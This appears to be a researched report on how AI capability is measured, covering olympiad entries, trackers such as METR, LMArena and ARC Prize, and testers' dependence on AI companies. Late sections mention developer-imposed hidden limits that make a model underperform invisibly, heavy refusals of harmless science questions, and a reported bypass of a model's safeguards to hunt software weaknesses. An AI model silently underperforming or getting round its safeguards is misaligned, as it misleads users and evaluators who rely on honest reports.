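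Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool, ran eight public models, had their answers graded blind, and shared the records of the runs. Its *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 30 points, one above the threshold for gold, at about 1/140 of the cost of Claude Fable 5. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a score of 30 must include at least two points of partial credit, without which the model would have had 28 and missed gold. Partial credit depends on the olympiad's confidential marking scheme, and Cline's graders presumably had to use their own. The result is convincing evidence that a very cheap model came close to gold, but not that it reached it.

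| Year | System | Points | Who arranged the marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | DeepMind's Lean-based systems | 28 | DeepMind |
| 2025 | DeepMind's version of Gemini | 35 | IMO |
| 2025 | OpenAI's unreleased model | 35 | OpenAI |
| 2025 | Public models | Under 17 | MathArena |
| 2026 | Huawei's agent | 42 | IMO |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's model and harness | 42 | IMO |
| 2026 | Four systems run by Das | 42 each | Das |
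| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | Cline |

It is still unclear who else entered the official process in 2026. When AFP's report came out, Huawei and Xiaohongshu were only the first to announce their scores, and no published rule required other entrants to do so. The scores in Das's test do not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic submitted anything to the organisers, and there is no good evidence that either company stayed away.

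At least six systems got full marks, so the olympiad could no longer separate the best ones. Even before that, six problems were too few for a precise measurement. If a system solves each problem independently with probability p, its chance of a perfect score is p⁶. A system that solves 90% of problems would therefore get full marks 53% of the time, and one that solves 61% would do so about 5% of the time. This makes a single perfect score weak evidence that a system can solve nearly every olympiad problem. The calculation is only a rough guide because real problems vary in difficulty, but systems with perfect scores could still differ considerably in reliability.

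### A separate contest for AI

In July 2025, a committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for students, discussed a warning about the "immense backlash" at the IMO over AI companies, mainly because of a lack of transparency, according to IOI's *IC 2025 Jul minutes* (2025). The warning came up because some AI companies had been invited to compete on site after talks about sponsorship, and the committee had not been involved.

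The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a contest in which school students build machine learning systems to solve set tasks, took a more formal approach. Alongside the 2026 event, held in Astana, Kazakhstan, from 2 to 8 August, the organisers created an AI Models Track with written rules. In this track, an AI system has to write the code that trains a model, with no help from people.

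The official rules (IOAI, 2026) set two six-hour sessions, on 4 and 6 August, with three problems in each. Entrants receive the problems when the students start. They run their AI systems on their own computers, but the code those systems write runs on standard hardware at Kaggle, which scores it. Each entry may make up to 50 submissions per problem. Repeated submissions leave some room to fit the code to the test, unless the final score uses data that gave no feedback during the session.

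Companies may enter open-weight models, models sold to the public and secret internal ones. Each organisation can enter up to three models, including at most one internal model. The first is free, sponsors get a second free, and every additional model costs €25,000. However, if a company has more than 500 employees, IOAI's *AI Model Track*, a page of questions and answers for entrants, treats each unit under its own vice-president as a separate organisation, giving Google DeepMind's departments as an example. A large company could therefore enter many more than three models and publicise whichever did best, though its entries would at least be registered openly, unlike Baidu's extra ImageNet accounts.

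IOAI's rules on human help are much clearer than anything the IMO had published. A person may start the system with a short prompt from IOAI and restart it with another if it stops. People may watch the output and fix a failed connection, but they may not correct or improve an answer. Entrants must also declare whether the system used the internet, search tools, several agents or instructions written by people. IOAI expects them to publish the time, the cost and the amount of text the model processed. Each system must write a short report on every problem, and IOAI publishes these reports.

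These rules address two of Dolinar's objections. Outsiders would learn something about the methods, and a jury could look for human involvement. To have a score verified, an entrant must give the jury confidential, timestamped records of the system's activity, including its inputs, outputs and tool use. These records would make undisclosed help harder to hide, though a jury that did not watch the run still has to trust that they are complete. The third objection, about computing power, remains. IOAI asks for the cost but does not limit it, so readers could see how much a company spent, but a richer company can still get a better score by spending more.

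An entrant can't withdraw after seeing a poor result, as a company could in effect do at the IMO. The entrant has 48 hours to decide whether to appear under its own name or a pseudonym, and only named entries can win medals. The leaderboard therefore includes poor scores, which protects the ranking from selective reporting, but readers may not be able to tell how a particular company performed.

Medals go only to models that the public can use, because the jury must be able to reproduce their results. Internal models appear in the ranking for reference. The rule is a sensible response to Xiaohongshu's case, where nobody could download the system that had scored 42. But it also gives companies less reason to enter their best unreleased systems, which outsiders know least about.

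The ranking shows only percentiles, and IOAI does not release the underlying scores. If the best system solved 40% of the tasks one year and 90% the next, it would rank at the top both times and readers would see no progress. IOAI says it will itself make any comparison with the students, "in bounded form". This avoids misleading headlines about medals but hides more than necessary.

The track is also less independent than it could be. Every participating organisation may nominate someone to the jury, subject to approval by IOAI's existing jury and board. A nominee would struggle to change a result, because the board and scientific committee make the final decisions and Kaggle does the scoring. But the jury verifies entries, and a company's representative could have an interest in how strictly it treats a rival's entry.

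IOAI wrote both documents before the contest, so they show how the organisers meant the track to work, but not whether leading companies took part or how they scored. Neither document names any entrants, though the page for entrants mentions interest from "several major AI labs". The rules require the organisers to publish the tasks and data within six weeks of the event. Anyone could then run public models on the tasks and report the scores, although the tasks would no longer be unseen.

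## How do independent trackers measure frontier AI models now?

The olympiads take place once a year, but AI companies release new models every few weeks. In between, outsiders rely on independent trackers. These are organisations, separate from the AI companies, that measure many models over time and publish the results. Five trackers illustrate the main methods.

| Tracker | Who chooses the tasks | Who runs the models | Who pays | When tasks become too easy |
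|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | Mostly other benchmark makers | Epoch AI and others | Grants, donations and commissions | Epoch AI adds harder benchmarks |
| METR | METR | METR | Donors | METR adds longer tasks |
| Artificial Analysis | Artificial Analysis, partly from public benchmarks | Artificial Analysis | Subscribers and clients | It replaces some of the tests |
| LMArena | Visitors to its website | LMArena | Investors and clients | There are no fixed tasks |
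| ARC Prize | ARC Prize Foundation | ARC Prize Foundation | Donors, including AI companies | It releases a new version |

### One scale for old and new models

A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common, because the old tests are now too easy and the new ones would have been far too hard for the 2023 model. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index compares them using models that were tested on both kinds. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, B's scores help to place A and C on the same scale.

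The calculation gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

and finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 150.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, GPT-5, which is rated 150, should score 50%, and a model rated 160 should score 73%. On an easier benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 120, they should score 95% and 98%. The easier benchmark hardly separates the two models, so their places in the index depend mainly on the harder one. The index can therefore still rank models after any one benchmark saturates, but the order at the top may depend on only a few hard benchmarks.

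Epoch AI publishes a range around each estimate, but the range cannot correct for faults in the underlying scores, such as the memorised problems in SWE-bench Verified. Some of those scores come from developers or benchmark owners. The formula also determines which improvements count as equal. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models had improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. That ratio is based on points on this scale and could change under a different formula.

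### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a research non-profit in California, estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes, which is usually much shorter. METR's tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours of human work, and most involve software.

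For each model, METR (2026) fits a curve of the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose a model completes eight of ten one-hour tasks and two of ten 16-hour tasks. The curve that fits both results has β = 1 and h = 4 hours, so the model's 50% time horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. If the model had completed one more of the 16-hour tasks, its 50% horizon would have been 5.6 hours, or 40% longer.

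METR's real estimates are sensitive for the same reason. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by repeating the estimate on random resamples of its task families, tasks and attempts. Many of its roughly 230 tasks are so short that a strong model nearly always succeeds, so they do little to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half. According to METR (2026), only 31 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest.

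The choice of curve adds uncertainty that these intervals leave out. *How to game the METR plot* points to the March 2025 estimate of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model had completed almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, so its horizon should arguably have been longer than an hour. But it had failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. The critique also objects that people were drawing conclusions about national rivalries and the arrival of human-level AI from about 14 tasks in the relevant range.

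For recent models, METR (2026) found that using other reasonable curves lowered its 50% horizon estimates by up to 35% and raised its 80% horizon estimates by up to 100%. METR also found that its fitting procedure had mistakenly added a penalty that the procedure's description did not mention. It corrected this in March 2026.

The long-term trend still has value despite these limitations. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two misplaces a model by about seven months of progress. That error matters little over six years, but it makes the ranking of two models released within a few months of each other very uncertain.

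A bigger difficulty is that the tasks are becoming too short for the models. No task takes a person more than 30 hours, so METR would have to extrapolate to estimate a horizon of several days. METR can write longer tasks, but paying experts to spend a week on each is expensive. METR also does not measure every model. It explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its list of estimates, that limited capacity may delay a measurement or make it skip a release.

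### An average of tests run by one company

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and the services that supply them, takes a simpler approach. It runs each model through a set of tests under its own procedure and publishes a weighted average of its scores, the Intelligence Index. The version it introduced in January 2026 had ten tests in four equally weighted groups: work as an agent, coding, general ability and scientific reasoning.

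Artificial Analysis runs all the tests itself, so the conditions are the same for every model. It estimates that its index is accurate to within about one point either way, but that margin covers only the variation between repeated runs, not the choice of tests or their weights. A company that wants a model for translation may have little use for an average in which coding counts for a quarter.

In the January version, Artificial Analysis also dropped three tests that had become too easy, including a well-known multiple-choice exam and a set of problems from a school mathematics contest, and added harder ones. The highest score fell from 73 to about 50, although no model had become worse. Readers can therefore compare scores within one version but not between the two. Epoch AI's index avoids this problem by estimating how hard each benchmark is.

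### Votes between two answers

LMArena gets its questions from visitors to its website. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning the models' names. LMArena then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, using the same curve as Elo ratings in chess. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025.

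Visitors keep submitting new prompts, and a comparison has no maximum score, so this test can't saturate in the usual way. It can still lose its value if visitors can no longer tell which of two plausible answers is correct, because they may then reward length, confident wording or flattery. LMArena adjusts its ratings for length and formatting, but adjusting for a likable tone is much harder.

The most serious criticism was that LMArena had let a few companies test many variants in private and publish only the score they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported this based on about two million comparisons involving 243 models. Meta had tested 27 variants in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

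The large companies also received much more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the votes, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. The researchers also showed that this data is valuable for training. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% LMArena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena, but their calculations can be judged separately from their motives.

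If each of Meta's 27 variants had received 3,000 votes against opponents of equal strength, the standard error of its rating would have been about 6 points. If the variants were equally good, luck alone would then have made the highest of their ratings about 13 points too high on average. That could change a model's rank when the leaders are close together, but it would not turn a mediocre model into a leading one.

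Choosing a variant that really suits the voters can have a much larger effect. Meta announced Llama 4 with the LMArena score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

LMArena replied that its policy on private testing had been public, that any developer could test privately, and that companies naturally want to know which version people prefer. It disputed some of the figures and the simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It also pointed out that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so a score that was too high by luck should fall. Continued voting is a good way to correct for luck, but new voters will still prefer a variant chosen to please them, and continued voting does nothing about the unequal access to data.

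After the Llama 4 episode, LMArena tightened its rules so that published scores would be for models the public could use. It also said it would change how it selects models for comparison, but it kept private testing. Limiting the number of privately tested variants, as Singh and colleagues proposed, would have made LMArena more like the ImageNet challenge, which limited submissions.

### Two tracks of the ARC Prize

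The ARC Prize Foundation runs an open competition and a tracker. Its tests grew out of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody should be able to prepare for a particular one. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025, and the foundation checked that at least two members of the public could solve each task.

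ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. Players get no instructions and must discover both the rules and the goal. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for a completed level as roughly (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a typical successful human player took and a is the number the system took. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. A system that needs fewer gets a small bonus.

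Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a system matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the fourth, which earns it 0.25 for that level, and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. The final score is the average over all the games.

The foundation uses these tests in two tracks. For the prize contest, entrants submit systems to Kaggle, which runs them on fully private tasks. The systems have no internet access, so nobody can enter GPT or Claude through its maker's servers. ARC Prize also requires the winners to publish their code. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, contest entries had $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents a task.

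In the other track, the foundation runs commercial models through their makers' interfaces. This sends the tasks to the companies' servers, so the foundation uses a separate, "semi-private" set and requires the companies not to keep the data. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* acknowledges that some of these tasks may leak over time. The foundation chooses which models to test, runs each test once and normally spends up to $10,000 on a run.

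In 2025 the commercial systems were clearly ahead. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVARC, a team from the chip company Nvidia, won the contest with 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents a task. According to Adaline Labs' *ARC-AGI In 2026* (2026), the foundation reported in December 2025 that the top verified commercial model was Claude Opus 4.5, with 37.6% at $2.20 a task. A harness from the company Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%, but also its cost from 81 cents to $31 a task.

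A year later, contest entries had caught up more than most people would have predicted from those numbers. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private tasks. Three other teams also passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. With 120 tasks, the standard error is about 4 points for a score of 24% and less than 3 for 91%, so chance cannot explain the rise.

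Better open-weight models probably explain much of it. NVARC had used a model with 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 2026 entry that compressed a 176-billion-parameter model to fit on four modest graphics cards. Several copies of the model wrote and tested small programs for each puzzle, and another step revised their answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many improvements combined rather than any single one.

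The ARC-AGI-3 scores rose even faster. At launch, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. The table gives the results Faisal reported in December 2026. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself, while the provider adapter uses the company's own system for preserving the model's reasoning between moves.

| System | Tasks | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
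| Tufa Labs, contest winner | Fully private | 72.56% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, standard harness | Semi-private | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, standard harness | Semi-private | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, provider adapter | Semi-private | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, standard harness | Semi-private | 49.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, provider adapter | Semi-private | 97.5% |

A small laboratory's open system scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra did in the standard harness, but this doesn't show that the open system is better, because the two tracks used different games and one set may be harder. ARC Prize suspected that the sets in its first test differed in difficulty, which is one reason it controlled difficulty more carefully in ARC-AGI-2.

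The budgets differ even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the costs for an earlier version of OpenAI's model. At its highest reasoning setting, that version scored 62.7% in the standard harness for about $26,000, well over the foundation's stated limit of $10,000. Its best result with the adapter was 99.9%, for about $19,000. Contest entries were limited to a fixed machine, and Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 system ran on one graphics card for nine hours.

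The tracks also measure different things. A contest team builds its system for these tasks and may give it tools for running code or instructions on how to explore a game. The commercial track is meant to test how a general-purpose model handles something new, so the foundation tries to exclude systems designed for ARC-AGI. A contest score therefore reflects a good deal of human ingenuity that the foundation tries to keep out of the commercial scores.

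Even two scores from the commercial track may not be comparable. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including The Next Web's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra's score came from the adapter. OpenAI objected to the foundation's original set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the foundation now labels the two kinds of result separately.

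Comparing the tracks by their scores on the semi-private tasks would be fairer. In 2025 the organisers used these tasks for both the contest's running leaderboard and commercial models, although budgets and preparation still differed. But teams could submit repeatedly and watch their scores, so these were also the questions they were most likely to have fitted their systems to.

Secrecy has not fully protected either track. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's written reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the grids, although the prompt never gave the colours. The foundation concluded that the training data had contained a lot of ARC-AGI material. A developer can train for the private tasks without seeing them, by having a model generate millions of similar puzzles, checking the solutions automatically and training on those that work. The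 foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones to make this harder. It now plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

### Which features of a contest are missing

The ARC Prize contest has most of the features of a neutral test, but the strongest commercial models can't enter. Independent trackers can test any commercially available model, even if its maker would never enter a contest, but they lack some of the contest's protections.

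Fresh questions are the hardest to provide. LMArena gets them from its visitors, but METR, Artificial Analysis and ARC Prize all reuse tasks from one model to the next. Reusing tasks makes scores comparable over time but gives the tasks more chances to leak. CASP avoids this problem because laboratories supply new proteins for each round, but nobody supplies the trackers with new week-long software tasks that experts have already timed.

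The trackers also have no common deadline. A company that releases its model in December can study how the models released in June failed, and ARC Prize even publishes replays of some games. This advantage makes it harder to work out which company has the better method, though it matters less to a customer who only wants to know which model is better now.

LMArena is the only tracker that assesses models blind. The others lose little in scoring by not doing so, because a computer can check a grid or a program the same way regardless of who produced it. But they know whose model they are running when they set time limits or decide whether to repeat a failed run. Publishing the code and the records of each run, as ARC Prize does for much of its testing, lets outsiders check these decisions afterwards.

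Finally, no tracker can make a company commit to publishing its score before it knows the score. LMArena's private tests are the clearest example, and ARC Prize's policy leaves a smaller gap. The foundation may test an unreleased model and must publish the result within 30 days of the model's release, but the policy sets no date if the company never releases the model. In IOAI's track for AI models, by contrast, an entrant that did badly could withhold its name but not its result.

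## What do independent testers depend on AI companies for?

Independent trackers choose their own tests, but they usually reach the leading models through an interface that the AI company controls. The company decides who may use a model, what happens to the questions and which settings are available, and it sometimes has a different model answer. In 2026 these decisions repeatedly left gaps in the published results, though the companies often had good reasons for them, such as preventing misuse or protecting trade secrets.

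### Keeping the questions secret

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic describes it and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has safeguards that block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and only a few trusted partners can use it.

From the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic kept all prompts and answers for 30 days, even for organisations whose data it had previously agreed not to store. This conflicted with ARC Prize's rule that companies must not keep its semi-private tasks. ARC Prize reuses those tasks, so a leak could spoil many scores besides Fable 5's. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 report in the newsletter The Batch, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 but promised to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

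Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Each prompt in a spying or extortion campaign may also look harmless on its own. Anthropic says that its staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log that they cannot alter records each time they do so. Anthropic's *API and data retention* adds that the company never trains models on retained data without the customer's express permission.

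These protections reduce the risk, but ARC Prize cannot check that they work. The earlier arrangement also relied on trust, because Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years even when it has agreed to store nothing, so the new policy increased an existing risk. Using Fable 5 through Amazon or Google would not have solved the problem, since either company would have kept the data for 30 days and both develop their own AI models. ARC Prize was right to be cautious with questions it could not easily replace, and Anthropic had a plausible security reason for its rule.

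The standoff was over by November. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, but doesn't explain what had changed. Anthropic still required 30-day retention for Fable 5.2 unless it expressly authorised an exception, and ARC Prize still required zero retention from every company. If both followed their own rules, Anthropic must have made an exception. It might have used a scheme introduced with Fable 5.1. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes the scheme as a way to avoid retention while safety monitoring continues on cloud systems that the customer controls. Other testers can't tell from the published score whether they could get the same terms.

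Fable 5 has scores of 98.5% and 89.2% on the two older ARC tests, but neither it nor Fable 5.1 has a score on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported in July that ARC Prize put "Fable-class" models at around 20%, but the results table contains no such score. For five months, readers could not properly compare Anthropic's Fable models with their rivals on ARC-AGI-3, while the best listed score rose from 7.78% to 99.95%.

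A missing score does not prove there was a dispute. Claude Opus 5.5 has no ARC-AGI-3 score either, although it is not among the models for which Anthropic requires retention. ARC Prize does not have the money or staff to test every model.

### Choosing the settings

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize tested it in July 2026. OpenAI found this puzzling, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's researchers read some of the model's attempts and blamed much of the model's confusion on the official harness.

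The harness kept GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier moves and the brief notes that went with them, but it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI ran the games again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3%, with the model writing about a sixth as much text. This score and the official 7.8%, which people often compare, came from different games.

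| Games | Official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 7.8% | No score |
| Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |

The new settings roughly tripled the score on the public games, but comparing 38.3% with 7.8% makes the increase look fivefold.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI also used its result to claim a lead over Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% in the official test. That comparison has the same flaw. If OpenAI's settings had helped by the same proportion on the semi-private games, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 22%, well behind Opus 5. This estimate is crude, and Opus 5 might also have scored higher with Anthropic's preferred settings.

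Identical software may not give every model equal conditions. ARC Prize had kept its harness simple so that all models would face the same conditions and their weaknesses would be easy to see. According to The Decoder, the main disagreement was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features already present in Anthropic's. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, replied that testers could not use harnesses built for the test, but could use general settings available to every customer. He recognised that allowing these settings could create "a potential parity issue" between companies, and would accept it if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

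OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests later supported OpenAI's main point. In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, in both the standard harness and one using OpenAI's context settings. With OpenAI's settings, the model scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning effort set to "none". In the standard harness, it scored 17.5% at the low level and 62.7% at the maximum, so changing the harness helped more than raising the reasoning effort.

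The standard harness is still defensible, since ARC Prize believes a truly general AI should manage with only its own notes, but the other harness better reflects what OpenAI's customers get. ARC Prize now runs both, but the summary table on its website has only one ARC-AGI-3 column. It lists 99.95% for GPT-6, which matches that model's result with OpenAI's settings, and 7.78% for GPT-5.6, which comes from the standard harness. Readers of the table could therefore repeat the mistake that news reports made when they compared the two models.

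### Time, money and explanations

A company that gives a tester early access also decides how long the tester has before the launch. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the foundation ran the model at only one reasoning level on ARC-AGI-3 because the testing window was short. It ran the model at two levels on the two older tests. Even if the company has innocent reasons for a tight schedule, the tester has less time to notice a wrong setting.

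Testing is also expensive. At list prices, the 12 runs that ARC Prize reported for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games add up to about $359,000. ARC Prize accepts free use of models from the companies that make them. It says it discloses these gifts, gives donors no say over what it tests or publishes, and keeps staff with a personal interest in a company out of decisions about that company. Three outside academics review its methods, but not each result. These rules are sensible, but if a company stopped providing free use, ARC Prize would have to find the money elsewhere or run fewer tests.

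Even with plenty of time and money, a tester may need the company's help to explain a score. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better logical reasoning. But The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic had developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, so the company could have trained the model on similar games without seeing the hidden ones.

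Guanghan Ning then ran Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It scored 43.4, statistically level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its gain over the older Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with familiar mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak result could be an isolated setback, and that the scores did not rule out a broader improvement. Testing it on other unfamiliar games could show how far the improvement extends, but only Anthropic knows what it trained the model on.

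### Which model gave the answer?

Because of Fable 5's safeguards, testers also did not always get answers from the model they were testing. Programs called classifiers screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and stopped flagged prompts from reaching Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and in its coding tool, Claude Code, the switch was recorded only in a separate log entry. Testers who used the programming interface received a refusal, and could then send the question to Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure.

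Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 for Anthropic before the launch and let Opus 4.8 take over some tasks. The combined score was 64.9, about five points ahead of the best model from any other company. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* puts Opus 4.8's share of the tasks at roughly 8%, so Fable 5 must have earned most of the score, but the result still doesn't measure Fable 5 alone.

Vals AI, a company that tests models on work tasks, published its results both ways.

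| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI's overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score barely changed, but on GPQA Diamond, the science test with 198 questions, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. If the two figures describe the same run, Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 75 questions that Fable 5 had refused. Fable 5 therefore refused at least 37.6% of the test and answered at most 62.4%. Since it got 55.56% of the whole test right, its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 89%, and higher if Opus 4.8 got any of the refused questions wrong. Neither published score therefore measures Fable 5's own accuracy.

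Leaving out the refused questions creates a different problem, since the remaining ones may be easier. Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, addressed this by comparing several models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. The comparison is fair for those tasks, but it gives little information about the refused ones, which made up about 35% of the test.

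How to score refusals depends on what the score is for. A biologist choosing a model needs to know how often it will refuse, so refusals should count as failures. That score would badly mislead someone studying the most dangerous things the underlying model could do, because a model that refuses every question about viruses may know a great deal about them. Measuring that knowledge requires a version without the safeguards, such as Mythos 5. Anthropic has a strong security reason not to give everyone access to that version, but it could still give access to testers it has vetted.

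Some safeguards were harder to detect. Hacker News' *System Card*, a discussion of Anthropic's launch document, quotes a passage about limits Anthropic placed on Fable 5's effectiveness in helping develop advanced language models. Anthropic set these limits partly because recent models could speed up their own development. Unlike the blocks on biology and cybersecurity, they would "not be visible to the user". A tester who asked Fable 5 to improve a training program and got a mediocre result could not tell whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had limited it. A visible refusal would at least have let the tester report the gap in the test.

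Companies can also change their safeguards after a test. Data Science Dojo reports that Fable 5.1 flagged 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests and 85% fewer harmless biology requests than Fable 5. It also reports that scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing, rose from 24.7% for Fable 5 to 52.6% for Fable 5.1. Part of that gain may come from fewer refusals rather than greater scientific ability.

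### Models that outsiders never see

Testers knew that Fable 5 existed and could examine part of what it did, but they can do much less with a model that a company uses only internally. On 5 October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. The first was that the number of steps needed to find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers (3SUM) must grow essentially as n². The second was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points (APSP) requires about n³ steps. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams explains in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

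The proof is excellent evidence that the model can do important mathematics, because anyone with the expertise can check it. A tracker could not have provided better evidence of that, but it would also have recorded the failures. A model that solved one of two such problems would be very different from one that solved one of 500, and the proof alone doesn't show which happened. To judge what the model could do routinely, outsiders also need to know how much computing it used and how much people helped.

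Leaving out internal models can also distort estimates of how fast AI is progressing. Suppose a company releases each model three months after first using it internally, and two years later the delay has grown to nine months. Over those 24 months, outsiders will have seen only 18 months of internal progress, so their charts will show progress a quarter slower than it was. If the delay had stayed at three months, the charts would have been late but shown the right pace. Trackers cannot correct for this unless companies disclose when they began using each model internally.

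### Permission to test

Testers can lose access to a model after its release. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government barred people who were not US citizens from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government acted after Amazon had apparently found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have it search for software weaknesses. Testers who had not finished in the first three days had to wait until the government lifted the restrictions.

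The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, usually tests new models before their release. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and said the government did this with every new frontier model. Kelly adds that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Neither company had answered questions from ITPro, which published Kelly's article, before it appeared.

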